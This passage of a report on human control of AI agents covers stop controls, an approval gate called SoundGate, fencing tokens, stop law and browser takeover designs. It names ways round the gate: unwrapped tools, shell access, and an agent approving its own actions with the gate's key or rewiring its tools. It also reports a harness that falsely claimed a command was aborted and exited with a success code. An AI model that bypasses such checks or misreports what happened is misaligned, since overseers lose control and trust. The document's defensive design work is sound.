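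Public bug reports show a similar pattern. Khan found 13 in which a stop control failed: six about repeated actions, two about cancellation and five about several approvals at once. None describes the failure he ranks as most serious, in which an action runs while a person is still deciding. He suggests that people may never notice this or may blame the tool, which is possible.

### A gate that every action must pass

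The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the framework. A developer wraps each consequential tool in about 20 lines of code, so that the tool asks the gate for permission immediately before it acts. The request names the run, gives the action a stable key such as "refund for order 1182", and states whether a person has to approve it. The gate then goes through four checks in a fixed order:

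1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.

If none of these applies, the gate releases the action. The framework still restarts steps and leaves threads running, but the gate's first check now catches actions from leftover threads, and its second catches repeated charges. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the gate blocked the failures that the probes had found in all six frameworks. In 20 customer-service episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

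For the web shop, though, the gate may make no difference. It holds only actions that the developer has marked as needing approval, and the rest of the run continues while one of them waits. An unmarked announcement would still go out. If the developer had marked it, the framework's own approval step might have held it too. The gate is more clearly useful against duplicate and late actions, for which the frameworks have no dependable check of their own.

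Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options when one branch needs approval. It can make every other change in the step wait for the answer, let those changes through, or send each change to a checkpoint outside the step's schedule. None of the tested frameworks makes the other changes wait, although this option looks attractive for an agent that works with people. Lookups could still run in parallel, and a person who takes half a minute to answer is already the slowest part of the process. Waiting would also hold the announcement even if nobody had foreseen that it was risky. After a rejection, the framework would then have to return the announcement to the model instead of sending it late.

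A gate also introduces problems. If it is down, wrapped tools do not run, which is appropriate for payments but inconvenient for everything else. A held action can wait forever unless a timer rejects it. If the framework generates a new key each time it restarts a step, the gate treats a repeated charge as new and releases it. More rigorous testing exposed two errors even in this small program, one of which could have released the same action twice.

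### Refusing a late action by its number

SoundGate recognizes late actions by a mark against the cancelled run. A fencing token would do the same by comparing numbers. In a hypothetical example that does not describe SoundGate, an agent is paying a 480-euro hotel bill when the user notices that the bill is for the wrong week.

| Time | What happens | Current number |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent starts preparing the payment under number 7 | 7 |
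| 10:00:04 | The user presses Stop, which raises the number | 8 |
| 10:00:09 | A leftover thread sends the payment with number 7, and the payment service refuses it | 8 |
| 10:02:00 | The user corrects the week and hands control back | 9 |
| 10:02:10 | The leftover thread tries again with number 7, and the service refuses it again | 9 |
| 10:02:20 | The agent sends the corrected payment with number 9, and the service accepts it | 9 |

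A simple "stopped" flag would not block the old payment at 10:02:10, because by then the user has let the agent continue and the flag would be off again. SoundGate prevents this in another way, by never reopening a cancelled run, so the agent has to continue under a new run name.

The thread must keep the number it received when the payment began. If it looked up the current number just before sending, it would get 9 and pay for the wrong week. The number must also rise before the harness reports to the user that the agent has stopped, or a payment could still go through after that report.

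The payment service in the example compares the numbers itself. If a service can't do this, a gate in front of it could compare them instead. Version checks on files are similar, but they detect a change in the content rather than a change of controller.

### Ways around the gate

An approval gate covers only the tool calls that pass through it, so if a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool runs without approval and without an error message. Llama generated names of nonexistent tools in 117 of 1,000 runs. A framework that passes unknown names to a general-purpose function could execute such a call outside the gate. An agent with a general shell is even harder to contain, because a single command can reach a mail service in many ways.

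Khan has the operating system close the other routes. On Linux, he restricted the tool's process so that it could open network connections only to the gate. A tool that a developer forgot to wrap then fails with a network error the first time someone uses it, which the developer will notice. The restriction doesn't cover files, connections between programs on the same machine, or shared memory. In his test, an unwrapped tool could use all three until he added separate rules against them. He has not built or tested equivalents for other operating systems.

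No gate can recall a payment request that it has already released or undo the first part of a two-part action. A gate also lets lookups continue while a change is on hold. The agent may therefore plan from stale state, although any new change it plans still has to pass the gate.

### What the model should hear after a stop

If the model isn't told what happened when the gate refuses a late payment, it will guess. Joshi proposes that after a stop, the harness should tell the model only what is true. His suggested messages distinguish between an action that nobody refused, one that did not run, one that did not finish and one that another agent stopped.

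These distinctions determine what the agent does after a handback. If the user presses Stop while an approval request is on the screen and the harness reports the request as "denied, do not retry", the agent may abandon a step she still wants. If the harness reports a half-finished payment as "did not run", the agent may pay again. In Joshi's design, a stop also withdraws every open approval request, because a late tap on Allow could otherwise start the action she stopped.

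The rule is hard to keep, and Joshi lists it as unresolved because his own harness broke it with its false report of an aborted command. The harness then exited with the code that normally means success, so any other program waiting for it would have treated the run as successful.

Combining the rule with a gate would help, since the gate records which actions it refused, and "did not run" is accurate for those. The gate may have no record of whether the outside service completed an action released shortly before the stop. The accurate message in that case is the "outcome unknown" warning that Joshi proposes for crashes.

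### What the law requires of a stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 4(d), the people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under paragraph 4(e), they must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The high-risk class covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that tidies someone's mailbox would normally fall outside it.

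Paragraph 4(d) fits a system that makes recommendations better than one that acts. A bank employee can override a recommendation to refuse a loan. Once customers have read an agent's announcement, there is nothing left to override, and reversing it means sending an apology. Paragraph 4(e) fits agents better, but a framework that reports a cancellation while a thread goes on to send an email would have trouble meeting it, because the system has not halted.

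A gate also cannot guarantee a "safe state". In card payments, the seller often reserves the money first and collects it later. If a user approves the reservation and then cancels the run, SoundGate blocks the collection, but the reservation stays on her card. Reaching a safe state would require another action to release the reservation, and someone has to decide whether the agent may still take that action after the stop.

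In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) writes that legal instruments seldom specify who may stop a system, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. He found binding requirements on stopping in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam.

As of early October 2026, the United States had no federal law for stopping AI, though a member of Congress had introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July. State AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, and according to Perez they give no one the power to interrupt a running system. A California bill would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

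Perez objects to the idea of a kill switch because a switch does not determine who should use it or when. He gives the example of a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose clothing caught in the steps. Passengers walked past a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and the man died ten days later. AI agents are also difficult to stop, he argues, because many parties share control of them. A stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and a capable system may work around it. He proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent, emergency powers over the infrastructure the agent runs on, and fallbacks for when a stop fails.

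The framework tests support having more than one place to stop an agent. Cancelling in the framework left the thread running, and a gate would have blocked the thread's calls to wrapped tools but not to unwrapped ones. If an agent may also work around a stop, the controls have to be somewhere the agent can't change them. SoundGate partly meets this requirement because it runs as a separate process and can require a secret key with each approval. However, an agent with access to that key could approve its own actions, and one that could reconfigure its tools could bypass the gate.

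Perez analysed 1,213 reported incidents to find out what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful system. In about 80% of them, nobody did. Where a stop had been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one, while the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. Two language models classified the incidents, so this split is approximate, but the result for agents is consistent with the probe results for the frameworks.

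None of the forty instruments gives a full account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. Rules for resuming matter even when nobody would be using a stop button, since LangGraph repeated its action after the person had approved.

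## Taking over and giving back a browser session

Stopping an agent is enough if the user wants nothing more from it. Often, though, she only wants to type a password or fix one field before the agent continues, so she needs a way to take control and then give it back. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, was probably the first widely known product with a button for this. It worked in a remote browser that the user could watch and take over at any point.

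### Takeover and watch mode in Operator

According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained its Operator agent to ask the user to take over when a task needed a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. While the user had control, Operator did not collect or screenshot what she entered. Since it saw web pages only through screenshots, it effectively could not see the page until she gave control back.

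In *watch mode*, Operator kept control of the browser but paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and she could resume the task when she returned. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes this mechanism, which applied on email services and other sites where a mistake could do serious harm. The software could detect whether she was active on the page but not whether she was reading it. Still, watch mode was safer in one respect than an agent that carries on until someone objects, because Operator did nothing while she was away.

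As a third safeguard, the model requested confirmation before actions such as sending an email or placing an order. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the finished model requested confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That seems optimistic, because it holds only if users rarely approve a mistake without noticing it.

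### What replaced the takeover button

In July 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent. The company promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop it at any point. When the user hands the browser back, the agent "attempts to continue from the prior workflow state" but may have to set up the run again or ask for another takeover, according to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*. Because that state predates the user's changes, an agent that relied on it too heavily would be working from outdated information.

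OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and refers users to ChatGPT Work, which includes a browser on a remote machine. In July 2026 this browser could neither sign in nor pay, and a task would stop if a site required either, according to that month's version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. When the agent reaches a login page, it stops and shows the form, and the user types her username, password and any two-factor code. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing before the form appears. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, and the model never sees them, according to the later version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

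The form hands over less control than Operator does. The user supplies a few values and never needs the mouse, so the only change for the agent is that it is now signed in. This seems the better design for passwords, but it doesn't help with a wrong date, which the user would have to correct through the chat or on the page itself.

The remote browser also stays signed in after the task ends, until the session expires or the user clears its data in ChatGPT's settings. Notebookcheck points out that the stored session cookie is enough to get into the account without the password or the second factor. Entering the password privately therefore limits what the model sees but not what it can do afterwards. Limiting the agent's actions would require giving it its own credentials.

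Anthropic's agent, Claude in Chrome, works in the user's own browser. The extension needs Chrome's debugger permission to click, type and take screenshots (Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome Safely*). The user needs no takeover button because her mouse and keyboard work in the same window. But unless she stops the agent first, she can start correcting a form while the agent is still filling it in.

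Anthropic relies more on approvals. In manual mode, Claude pauses before each action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In automatic mode, a classifier compares planned actions with the user's request, and Claude proceeds with those classified as safe, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Automatic approval is now the default in the side panel that runs Claude's Cowork sessions. Anthropic advises users to stop a task immediately if Claude opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. Automatic approval spares users many trivial questions, but they have to notice any errors the classifier misses.

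OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar choice between a browser with its own logins and a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing tabs and accounts. In both cases, the user types credentials into the browser and never into the chat.

### What the agent learns from a takeover

An agent that does not see the user's actions during a takeover cannot leak her password, but it also resumes without a record of what she did. This hardly matters after a login, because the page shows that she is signed in. It is a bigger problem when she has made a correction. If she moves a return flight from Sunday to Monday, the agent can read the new date but cannot tell from the page that she chose it deliberately. If its instructions still list Sunday, it may treat her correction as an error and change it back.

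Bytebot, an agent that operates a whole desktop, instead logs every click, drag, scroll and key press during a takeover in the same format as its own actions, and takes a screenshot for each one. Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* recommends this for teaching the agent a procedure by demonstration, and suggests that users explain their clicks in the chat as they go. It also warns them not to enter anything they don't want captured.

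Bytebot has a separate Desktop tab that it doesn't record, where a user can enter her account passwords before a task begins. The tab is meant for use outside tasks, so it doesn't help when a shop requests a card number at the end of one. She would have to type that number while Bytebot is recording.

Bytebot's takeover is a latched override, meaning that it stays on until the user releases control. If the user closes the task view without doing so, the task remains stuck in takeover mode, and neither the user nor the agent works on it. Reminding the user would be better than using a timer to return control to the agent, because the user may have left a form half corrected.

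Instead of recording all of a takeover or none of it, a harness could compare the page before and after and tell the agent which fields changed, while hiding the contents of password and card fields. The agent would learn that the return date is now Monday and that someone has entered a card, but not the card number. The harness also has to hide those fields after the handback. If the card number is still on the page, the agent's first new screenshot may show it, even if nobody recorded the takeover.

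In the browser service described in Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the script that controls the browser sends a request with instructions for a person, such as "Please log in". The person opens a live view of the page, does the work and selects "Done" or "Failed". The service reports this result to the script, which then resumes. The script can also check at any time whether a handover is still active and how long it has lasted.

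Selecting "Done" doesn't show what the person changed, and she might select it by mistake. In another Cloudflare example, the script waits until the page contains the username of a signed-in account. This checks directly whether the sign-in worked, and a developer could easily require both this check and "Done".

If the developer sets a timeout and the person doesn't finish in time, the script receives a failure rather than a success. But in Cloudflare's main example, the request stays open for ten minutes while the link to the live view expires after five. A person who first opens the link in the seventh minute would presumably find that it had expired, and the script would keep waiting for her.

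### Locking the agent out

Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser that developers can connect to their own agents, can lock the agent out of a session. Each session has two streams. The automation stream carries the agent's commands, such as opening an address or filling in a form, and the live view shows the page to a person, who can also interact with it. One API call disables the automation stream and another enables it again. AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* recommends disabling the stream when a person needs to enter login details that the agent should not see.

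The browser service enforces the block, but an agent with permission to change the setting could let itself back in. The call requires a separate permission, according to AWS's *update_browser_stream*, and developers should withhold it from the agent. AgentCore also has a second way to control the browser, a function that sends mouse clicks and keystrokes at the operating-system level. The switch names only the automation stream, so developers should test whether this function still works during a takeover.

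The switch also has the same weakness as the "stopped" flag in the hotel-bill example. If an old click is retried after the stream is enabled again, it goes through unless the browser checks a fencing token.

LlamaIndex's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser Tools* shows how a developer might use such a control from an agent framework. The example calls `take_control()` to pause automation, lets the person work in the live view, and then calls `release_control()`. It doesn't pass the agent any information about what the person did.

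Releasing control can also fail outright. AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* describes buttons for taking over from automation and releasing control. A user reported in GitHub issue 518 that these buttons broke the agent's connection to the session. His agent ran on AWS's managed harness and had to get past a company login with a one-time code sent by email.

He clicked "Take control", completed the login and clicked "Release control". After that, every command from the agent failed with an error that the page or browser had been closed, and the signed-in session was lost. He got the same result with three ways of coordinating the handover. In one of them, the agent demonstrably did not touch the browser while he had control, so the failure could not have been caused by both using it at once.

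The login persisted when he typed it into the live view without clicking "Take control" first. The agent then had to reconnect and read the current page, because its reference to the pre-login page no longer worked. This workaround skips the lockout, so the person and the agent can both act during the login.

This is one user's account of one configuration, and he had already corrected an earlier version after further testing. He asked AWS whether the broken connection was a bug or intended, and AWS may have fixed it since. The failure is still plausible, because software that controls a browser usually holds a reference to a particular page, and that reference can become useless if a lockout cuts the connection. A lock that blocks commands but keeps the session open would avoid this. If the service can't provide one, the harness needs a tested way to reconnect.

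### The procedure on a half-filled payment form

Suppose the agent from the Lisbon booking has reached the hotel's payment form. The flight cost 330 euros, and the total has to stay below 600. The agent has entered an arrival time of 16:00 and chosen a non-refundable rate of 240 euros. The card fields are still empty, and the user wants to fill them in herself. She also notices a refundable rate of 265 euros and prefers it.

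1. The harness stops new actions. The model may go on writing, but none of its proposals reach the browser.
2. The harness settles actions in flight. If a request to save the form is still on its way, the harness waits a few seconds for the result. If none arrives, it records the outcome as unknown.
3. The browser service locks the agent out and raises the control number, so that it can refuse late clicks.
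4. The harness shows the user the state: she has control, the agent chose the 240-euro rate, the card is missing, and nobody has paid.
5. The user acts. She selects the refundable rate and enters her card.
6. The harness records what changed, without the card details.
7. The agent reads the page afresh. It discards its old screenshot and any click it had planned.
8. The agent states the remaining task, and the user confirms or corrects it.
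9. The browser service raises the number again and releases the lock.

In this example, when the user changes the rate, the hotel's website clears the arrival time without her noticing. The record then contains both her deliberate change and an unintended one.

| Field | What the agent last saw | After the takeover | What the harness tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Non-refundable, 240 euros | Refundable, 265 euros | The user changed it; keep it |
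| Arrival time | 16:00 | Empty | The website cleared it |
| Card | Empty | Filled in | Filled in, contents hidden |
| Payment | Not sent | Not sent | Nobody has paid |

The agent can now propose to enter the 16:00 arrival time again, check that 330 plus 265 euros is below 600, and ask before it presses Pay. Without the record, it might restore the cheaper rate or submit the form without an arrival time. If the user had pressed Pay herself, the last row would matter most.

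The order of steps 2 and 3 depends on the situation. If the agent is cut off before its last request finishes, it may be unclear whether the request succeeded. That risk is reasonable if the agent is about to send money to the wrong person, so an alarmed user should get the lock first. If the user only wants to enter card details, it is better to wait a few seconds for the request to finish.

Step 7 requires a lock that blocks clicks and typing but still allows reading. AgentCore's switch disables the whole automation stream, so an agent that depends on that stream cannot read the page until the developer re-enables it. The harness would then have to block the agent's actions itself until the user confirms the remaining task.

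The user would notice only a few of the nine steps for entering a card number. She presses a button, edits the form, presses another button and confirms one sentence. The confirmation is unnecessary for a plain login.

### When people take over and whether they return control

The best data on how people take over from an agent in a browser come from CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web tasks presented in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten they chose themselves. They used CowPilot, a Chrome extension in which GPT-4o highlights the action it proposes. Users can let the agent proceed, pause it or take over as often as they like.

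Most interventions were short. On the set tasks, people acted for 24 seconds on average and the agent for 93. On their own tasks, people acted for 14 seconds and the agent for 72. The paper gives conflicting numbers for how many actions people took. Its averages per task imply about 500 in total, which would be about a sixth of all steps, but its introduction gives 1,476, which would be about a third.

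The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how often, how much and when they intervened, and whether the agent acted again afterwards:

| Group | Interventions | Handback |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost none | Rarely arises |
| Takeover | Few, usually late in the task | Low |
| Hands-on | Many, fairly late | Medium |
| Collaborative | Selective, earlier in the task | High |

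The paper reports handback only in these broad terms, without percentages. It counts control as returned only if the agent takes at least one more action, so a user who makes the final click of a task counts as keeping control, although there was nothing left to hand back. This probably exaggerates how unwilling the takeover group was to return control, since its members tended to step in near the end. Four groups are a lot to find among twenty people, especially when the researchers fixed the number in advance.

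Even so, the differences matter for design. A user who finishes the task herself needs a fast takeover but not an elaborate handback. Someone who steps in early and returns control every time would benefit from the whole procedure but be annoyed if each step were slow.

If software could predict when a person wants to intervene, the agent could pause at that moment and otherwise leave her alone. The researchers trained models to do this. The best one was right on 85.3% of test steps, the same accuracy as a program that never predicts an intervention, because people intervened in only 37 of the 251 steps. The researchers report that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but these gains look large because the untrained versions of the same models were right less than a quarter of the time.

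The trained model was more useful than that program. The published rates imply that it predicted 16 interventions, 8 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 that occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, caught 21 of the 37 but would have interrupted the user 95 times. Neither is good enough to replace a takeover button that the user can press at any time.

One of the paper's smaller tests is relevant to what to record during a takeover. Claude's accuracy in predicting interventions rose from 76.3% to 81.4% when its input included the person's earlier actions. These percentages match 45 and 48 correct answers out of 59, so the gain may come from only three steps.

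The researchers also built their predictions into a working agent, PlowPilot, which asks for help only when it predicts that the user will step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated CowPilot. The difference may partly reflect different users, because only four of the sixteen had used both agents and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. Participants did report that PlowPilot rarely interrupted them unnecessarily.

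### When the instructions change halfway

A handback also requires the agent to change its plan. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with a benchmark called InterruptBench. They took 165 web tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and rewrote each task so that the first instruction was incomplete, wrong or too strict. An agent worked until it had completed 60% of the steps it would have taken uninterrupted. Then a simulated user sent a message that supplied the missing detail, corrected the error or dropped the extra condition.

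The team tested six models. The table gives the share of tasks that the strongest and weakest models completed, calculated from the paper's case counts. The hotel examples are only illustrations.

| Message | Example | Claude Opus 4.5, without and with the message | Mistral Large 3, without and with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "It needs to include breakfast" | 13%, 55% | 8%, 22% |
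| Revision | "I meant Friday, not Thursday" | 2%, 54% | 2%, 18% |
| Retraction | "Forget about the pool" | 30%, 52% | 13%, 19% |

The messages helped, and most agents that recovered did so within about ten more actions. But even Opus failed nearly half the tasks after receiving everything it needed. Zou and colleagues conclude that interruptions remain a bottleneck. Their comparison can't show how much of the failure the interruptions caused, because the uninterrupted agents never received the correct instruction. Opus might have failed many of these tasks even with the full instruction from the start.

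In a later experiment, Opus completed 42% of the tasks when the necessary information arrived in three separate messages of mixed kinds, compared with 52% to 55% when a single message completed the instruction. This suggests that repeated corrections make the agent less likely to complete a task, although the wording of the tasks also differed.

The paper also reports that weaker models do worse when interrupted late, because they have more old work to reconcile. Opus did better with late interruptions, completing 47% of tasks when the message came after a fifth of the steps and 57% when it came after four fifths. The evidence about the weaker models is unreliable because, for three of the four interruption points, the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical to the last decimal on all five websites, which is almost certainly a copying error. The models date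 from 2025, and newer ones may handle interruptions better.

When a user changes a request, the agent has to update the page as well as read the message. In one task from the benchmark, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a local museum. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

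In InterruptBench the user only sends a message, whereas the user in the payment form example edits the page directly and may not tell the agent. An agent that overlooks a field after being told about a change could well overlook one that somebody edited silently, but neither study measured this. Researchers could easily build a test from the same tasks by pausing a run, changing one field by hand, letting the agent continue, and counting how often it notices the change.

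## Working at the same time on one canvas or desktop

The payment-form procedure never lets the user and the agent act at the same time. That is sensible when the next click may spend money, but it is slow and may be too strict for some work. Two designers can move boxes around the same drawing without handing over control. A person and an agent could do the same if the agent can tell the person's changes from its own and the shared tool accepts input from both.

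### Designers and an agent on one canvas

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shares a canvas with a designer in Figma, a design program in which several people can edit together. A team led from KAIST, a university in South Korea, built the agent to take spoken requests and draw step by step, so that the designer can watch each frame and button appear.

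In Study 1, ten professional designers worked with the agent for 15 minutes on one section of a web page and for 25 minutes on a whole page. Watching the agent draw helped them. One designer saw where the opening section was heading and started collecting reference images for the next one. Most also wanted to join in, for example by showing the agent a change instead of describing it.

But the agent only compared the canvas before and after each of its own steps, without recording who had changed what. If a designer moved a heading in the meantime, the agent might mistake the move for an error in its own work and put the heading back. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Several said they had already learned from using other agents not to interrupt. This differs from the usual problem of stale state because the agent's view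 of the canvas was up to date.

For Study 2, the team rebuilt the agent to track the designer's actions and named it CLEO. Twelve designers each worked with it for 70 minutes after a warm-up, and the next day they reviewed recordings of the session with the researchers. The logs contain 255 turns, each consisting of one request and everything the agent did in response. Designers often did several things in one turn, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

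| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.2% |
| Left CLEO alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked concurrently | 33.7% |
| Corrected CLEO by voice or gave it a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped CLEO | 7.1% |

In the concurrent turns, designers did one of five things: edited the same element as CLEO, demonstrated a change by hand, finished a step that CLEO had not reached, copied a finished part for their own use, or duplicated unfinished work and developed the copy elsewhere. A designer working on a copy isn't competing with the agent, so the two probably changed the same object in well below a third of turns.

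Designers made many of these interventions for reasons other than errors. In 14.5% of turns the designer wanted to see or use a result sooner, and in 9.8% the work had reached a stage where she wanted to refine the details herself. A more capable agent would not remove those reasons for joining in, and strict turn-taking would make it harder to act on them.

### How CLEO tells edits apart

CLEO works in up to ten rounds per request. After each round, a language model receives the list of operations that CLEO performed, their results, and the canvas before and after. It attributes any change that the operations don't explain to the designer. For example, if CLEO draws a blue button 200 pixels wide and the canvas then shows a green one of that width, the model attributes the colour change to the designer. Between requests CLEO is idle, so every change counts as the designer's.

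CLEO uses another prompt to decide whether the edit changes its plan, with a strong preference for keeping the plan. The plan changes only if the edit clearly contradicts the overall goal or the designer says she wants something else. The green button is a styling detail, so the plan stays the same, and CLEO has a further instruction not to turn the button blue again. If CLEO was building a page around a single photo and the designer pasted in a grid of twelve, the plan should change. If she completes a pending item herself, CLEO should skip it, and if she copies one of CLEO's elements, CLEO should leave the copy alone.

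CLEO gets full details only for the top level of elements, so it can miss a change to a label inside a button inside a card, a limitation noted in its prompt. It could also mistake a layout shift for the designer's own change. When CLEO inserts an element, Figma's automatic layout may move the neighbouring ones, and CLEO might then protect their new positions as if the designer had wanted them.

CLEO can also overwrite a designer's edit without detecting it. Suppose CLEO has already decided on a round of operations, one of which paints the button blue. The designer turns the button green just before that operation runs, and CLEO then paints it blue. The canvas now matches what CLEO expected, so the comparison finds no edit by the designer. CLEO's instructions to carry out many operations in each round make this more likely.

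Even when CLEO recognizes an edit, it can misjudge how widely to apply it. A designer may round the corners of one card because she wants all the cards rounded, but CLEO may leave the others square because its plan ignores styling changes. CLEO is also instructed not to overwrite her work, but no lock prevents it from doing so.

Son and colleagues do not report how often CLEO attributed a change correctly. Locking the agent out of whichever element the designer has selected would prevent the lost edit, however accurate CLEO's attributions are. This would apply the single-controller rule to one element at a time instead of the whole canvas.

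The two studies show that designers will work alongside an agent when they expect it to respect their edits. Neither study measured whether this is faster than taking turns or leads to better pages. The studies also can't show that tracking edits made the difference between Study 1 and Study 2, because CLEO also gained a stop button and could take spoken corrections while working.

Design work tolerates mistakes unusually well because a canvas consists of separate objects and errors are easy to see and undo. On a payment form, a single click submits every field and may be irreversible. It therefore makes sense for a person and an agent to control different elements of a canvas at the same time, but only one of them should control a payment form.

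### When the user switches windows

Figma gives each collaborator a separate cursor, but an ordinary desktop has one pointer, one clipboard, and one window that receives all typed input. That window has the *keyboard focus*, and *focus contention* occurs when two parties need the focus at once.

Suppose an agent is reviewing supplier contracts in a spreadsheet on the user's computer. It is about to type "Do not renew" next to one supplier and press Enter. The user has a chat open with that supplier.

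| Time in seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The agent takes a screenshot, which shows the spreadsheet in front |
| 3.0 | The model decides to type "Do not renew" and press Enter |
| 3.1 | The harness checks that the spreadsheet still has the focus, and it does |
| 3.2 | The user clicks on the chat window |
| 3.3 | The harness sends the keystrokes, which the operating system delivers to the chat |
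| 3.7 | Enter sends "Do not renew" to the supplier |

The check at 3.1 seconds only shortened the dangerous gap, from more than three seconds to a fifth of a second. Checking once also isn't enough, because typing takes time. If the user had clicked halfway through the phrase, "Do not" would have gone into the spreadsheet and "renew" would have gone to the supplier. A fencing token would help only if the operating system checked it for every keystroke, since the chat program cannot distinguish the agent's typing from the user's.

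The agent can also misdirect the user's typing. If it brings its own window to the front while the user is typing a password, part of the password ends up in the agent's document. A shared clipboard can cause a similar problem. If the agent copies an address and the user then copies a paragraph of a private letter, the agent pastes that paragraph into the address field.

There are three main ways to avoid this:

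| Design | What happens to "Do not renew" | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits until the user is idle | The agent types it once she has left the keyboard and mouse alone for a minute | She comes back while it is typing |
| The agent acts on a named window in the background | The text goes to the spreadsheet, whichever window is in front | The spreadsheet program may not support it |
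| The agent has its own session | The agent types on a separate desktop | Both may still change the same file |

The simplest approach is for the agent to wait until the person is idle, but this wastes the most time, and a person who is reading appears idle to the software. Operator's watch mode did almost the reverse, letting the agent work only while the user was active on the page. An agent that waits for the user to leave avoids interfering with their typing, but it also works when they are least likely to notice a mistake.

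### Acting on a window in the background

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, describe a harness for agents that work on people's own computers. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, starts from the principle that an agent there cannot assume it has the pointer, the keyboard or the focused window to itself. The harness therefore tries the least intrusive method first:

1. It acts on a named element through the *accessibility tree*, a list of a window's buttons and fields that operating systems maintain for aids such as screen readers. The agent can set the value of a spreadsheet cell this way without moving the pointer.
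2. If that fails, it sends a click or text to a position in a particular window.
3. As a last resort, it uses the ordinary pointer and keyboard in the foreground, after coordinating with the user.

With the supplier contracts, either of the first two methods would keep the text out of the chat if the spreadsheet program accepts input in the background. Some programs don't, and a click at a position in a window may still bring that window to the front. In the third case, the harness could ask the user for control of the keyboard and block her input for the half second it needs.

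Background control also requires the agent to look at the right window. In one shopping task, the agent needed an Amazon page while the login page of Taobao, another shop, was in front. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra requested a screenshot of the Amazon page. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, using the same harness, requested a screenshot of the whole desktop, which showed Taobao, and then brought Amazon to the front. This would have interrupted anyone working on that computer. A harness designed to avoid interruptions is therefore only part of the solution if it leaves such choices to the model.

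A window can also move or change while the agent is deciding what to do. The harness discards its references to elements when it resets or switches a target, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the window could still change before the click. They tested the harness on four macOS tasks, such as filling in a visa form and comparing hotels. In the selected runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all four, while Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max completed three each. The tests did not measure how much the agents disturbed a person at work, so they provide little evidence about sharing a computer.

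The large American developers seem to be moving in a similar direction, judging by Zhou and colleagues' summary of the developers' documentation. OpenAI's Codex can operate graphical programs on macOS and Windows, and on macOS it can run limited tasks in the background while the user works elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude, in Cowork and Claude Code, first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar. It takes over the mouse, keyboard and screen only if there is no connector. An agent that adds a meeting through a calendar connector needs no window, so it doesn't compete with the user for the desktop until it needs to use a program that has no connector.

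### Giving the agent its own desktop

On Windows, Microsoft gives the agent its own desktop, called an *agent workspace*. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent can work there in parallel with the user and has only limited access to what she is doing on her desktop. She can monitor the agent in its workspace and take over. Copilot Actions, the Windows agent that uses this workspace, runs under an agent account instead of the user's. The feature was experimental at launch. Microsoft began rolling it out gradually to Windows Insiders, who test unreleased versions, in November 2025, according to its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

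In such a workspace, the agent's keystrokes go to its own desktop, so "Do not renew" could not reach the chat. The separate account could also make it easier to tell who changed something, because an operating system can record which account saved a file. CLEO has to use pictures and lists of elements to infer who made a change.

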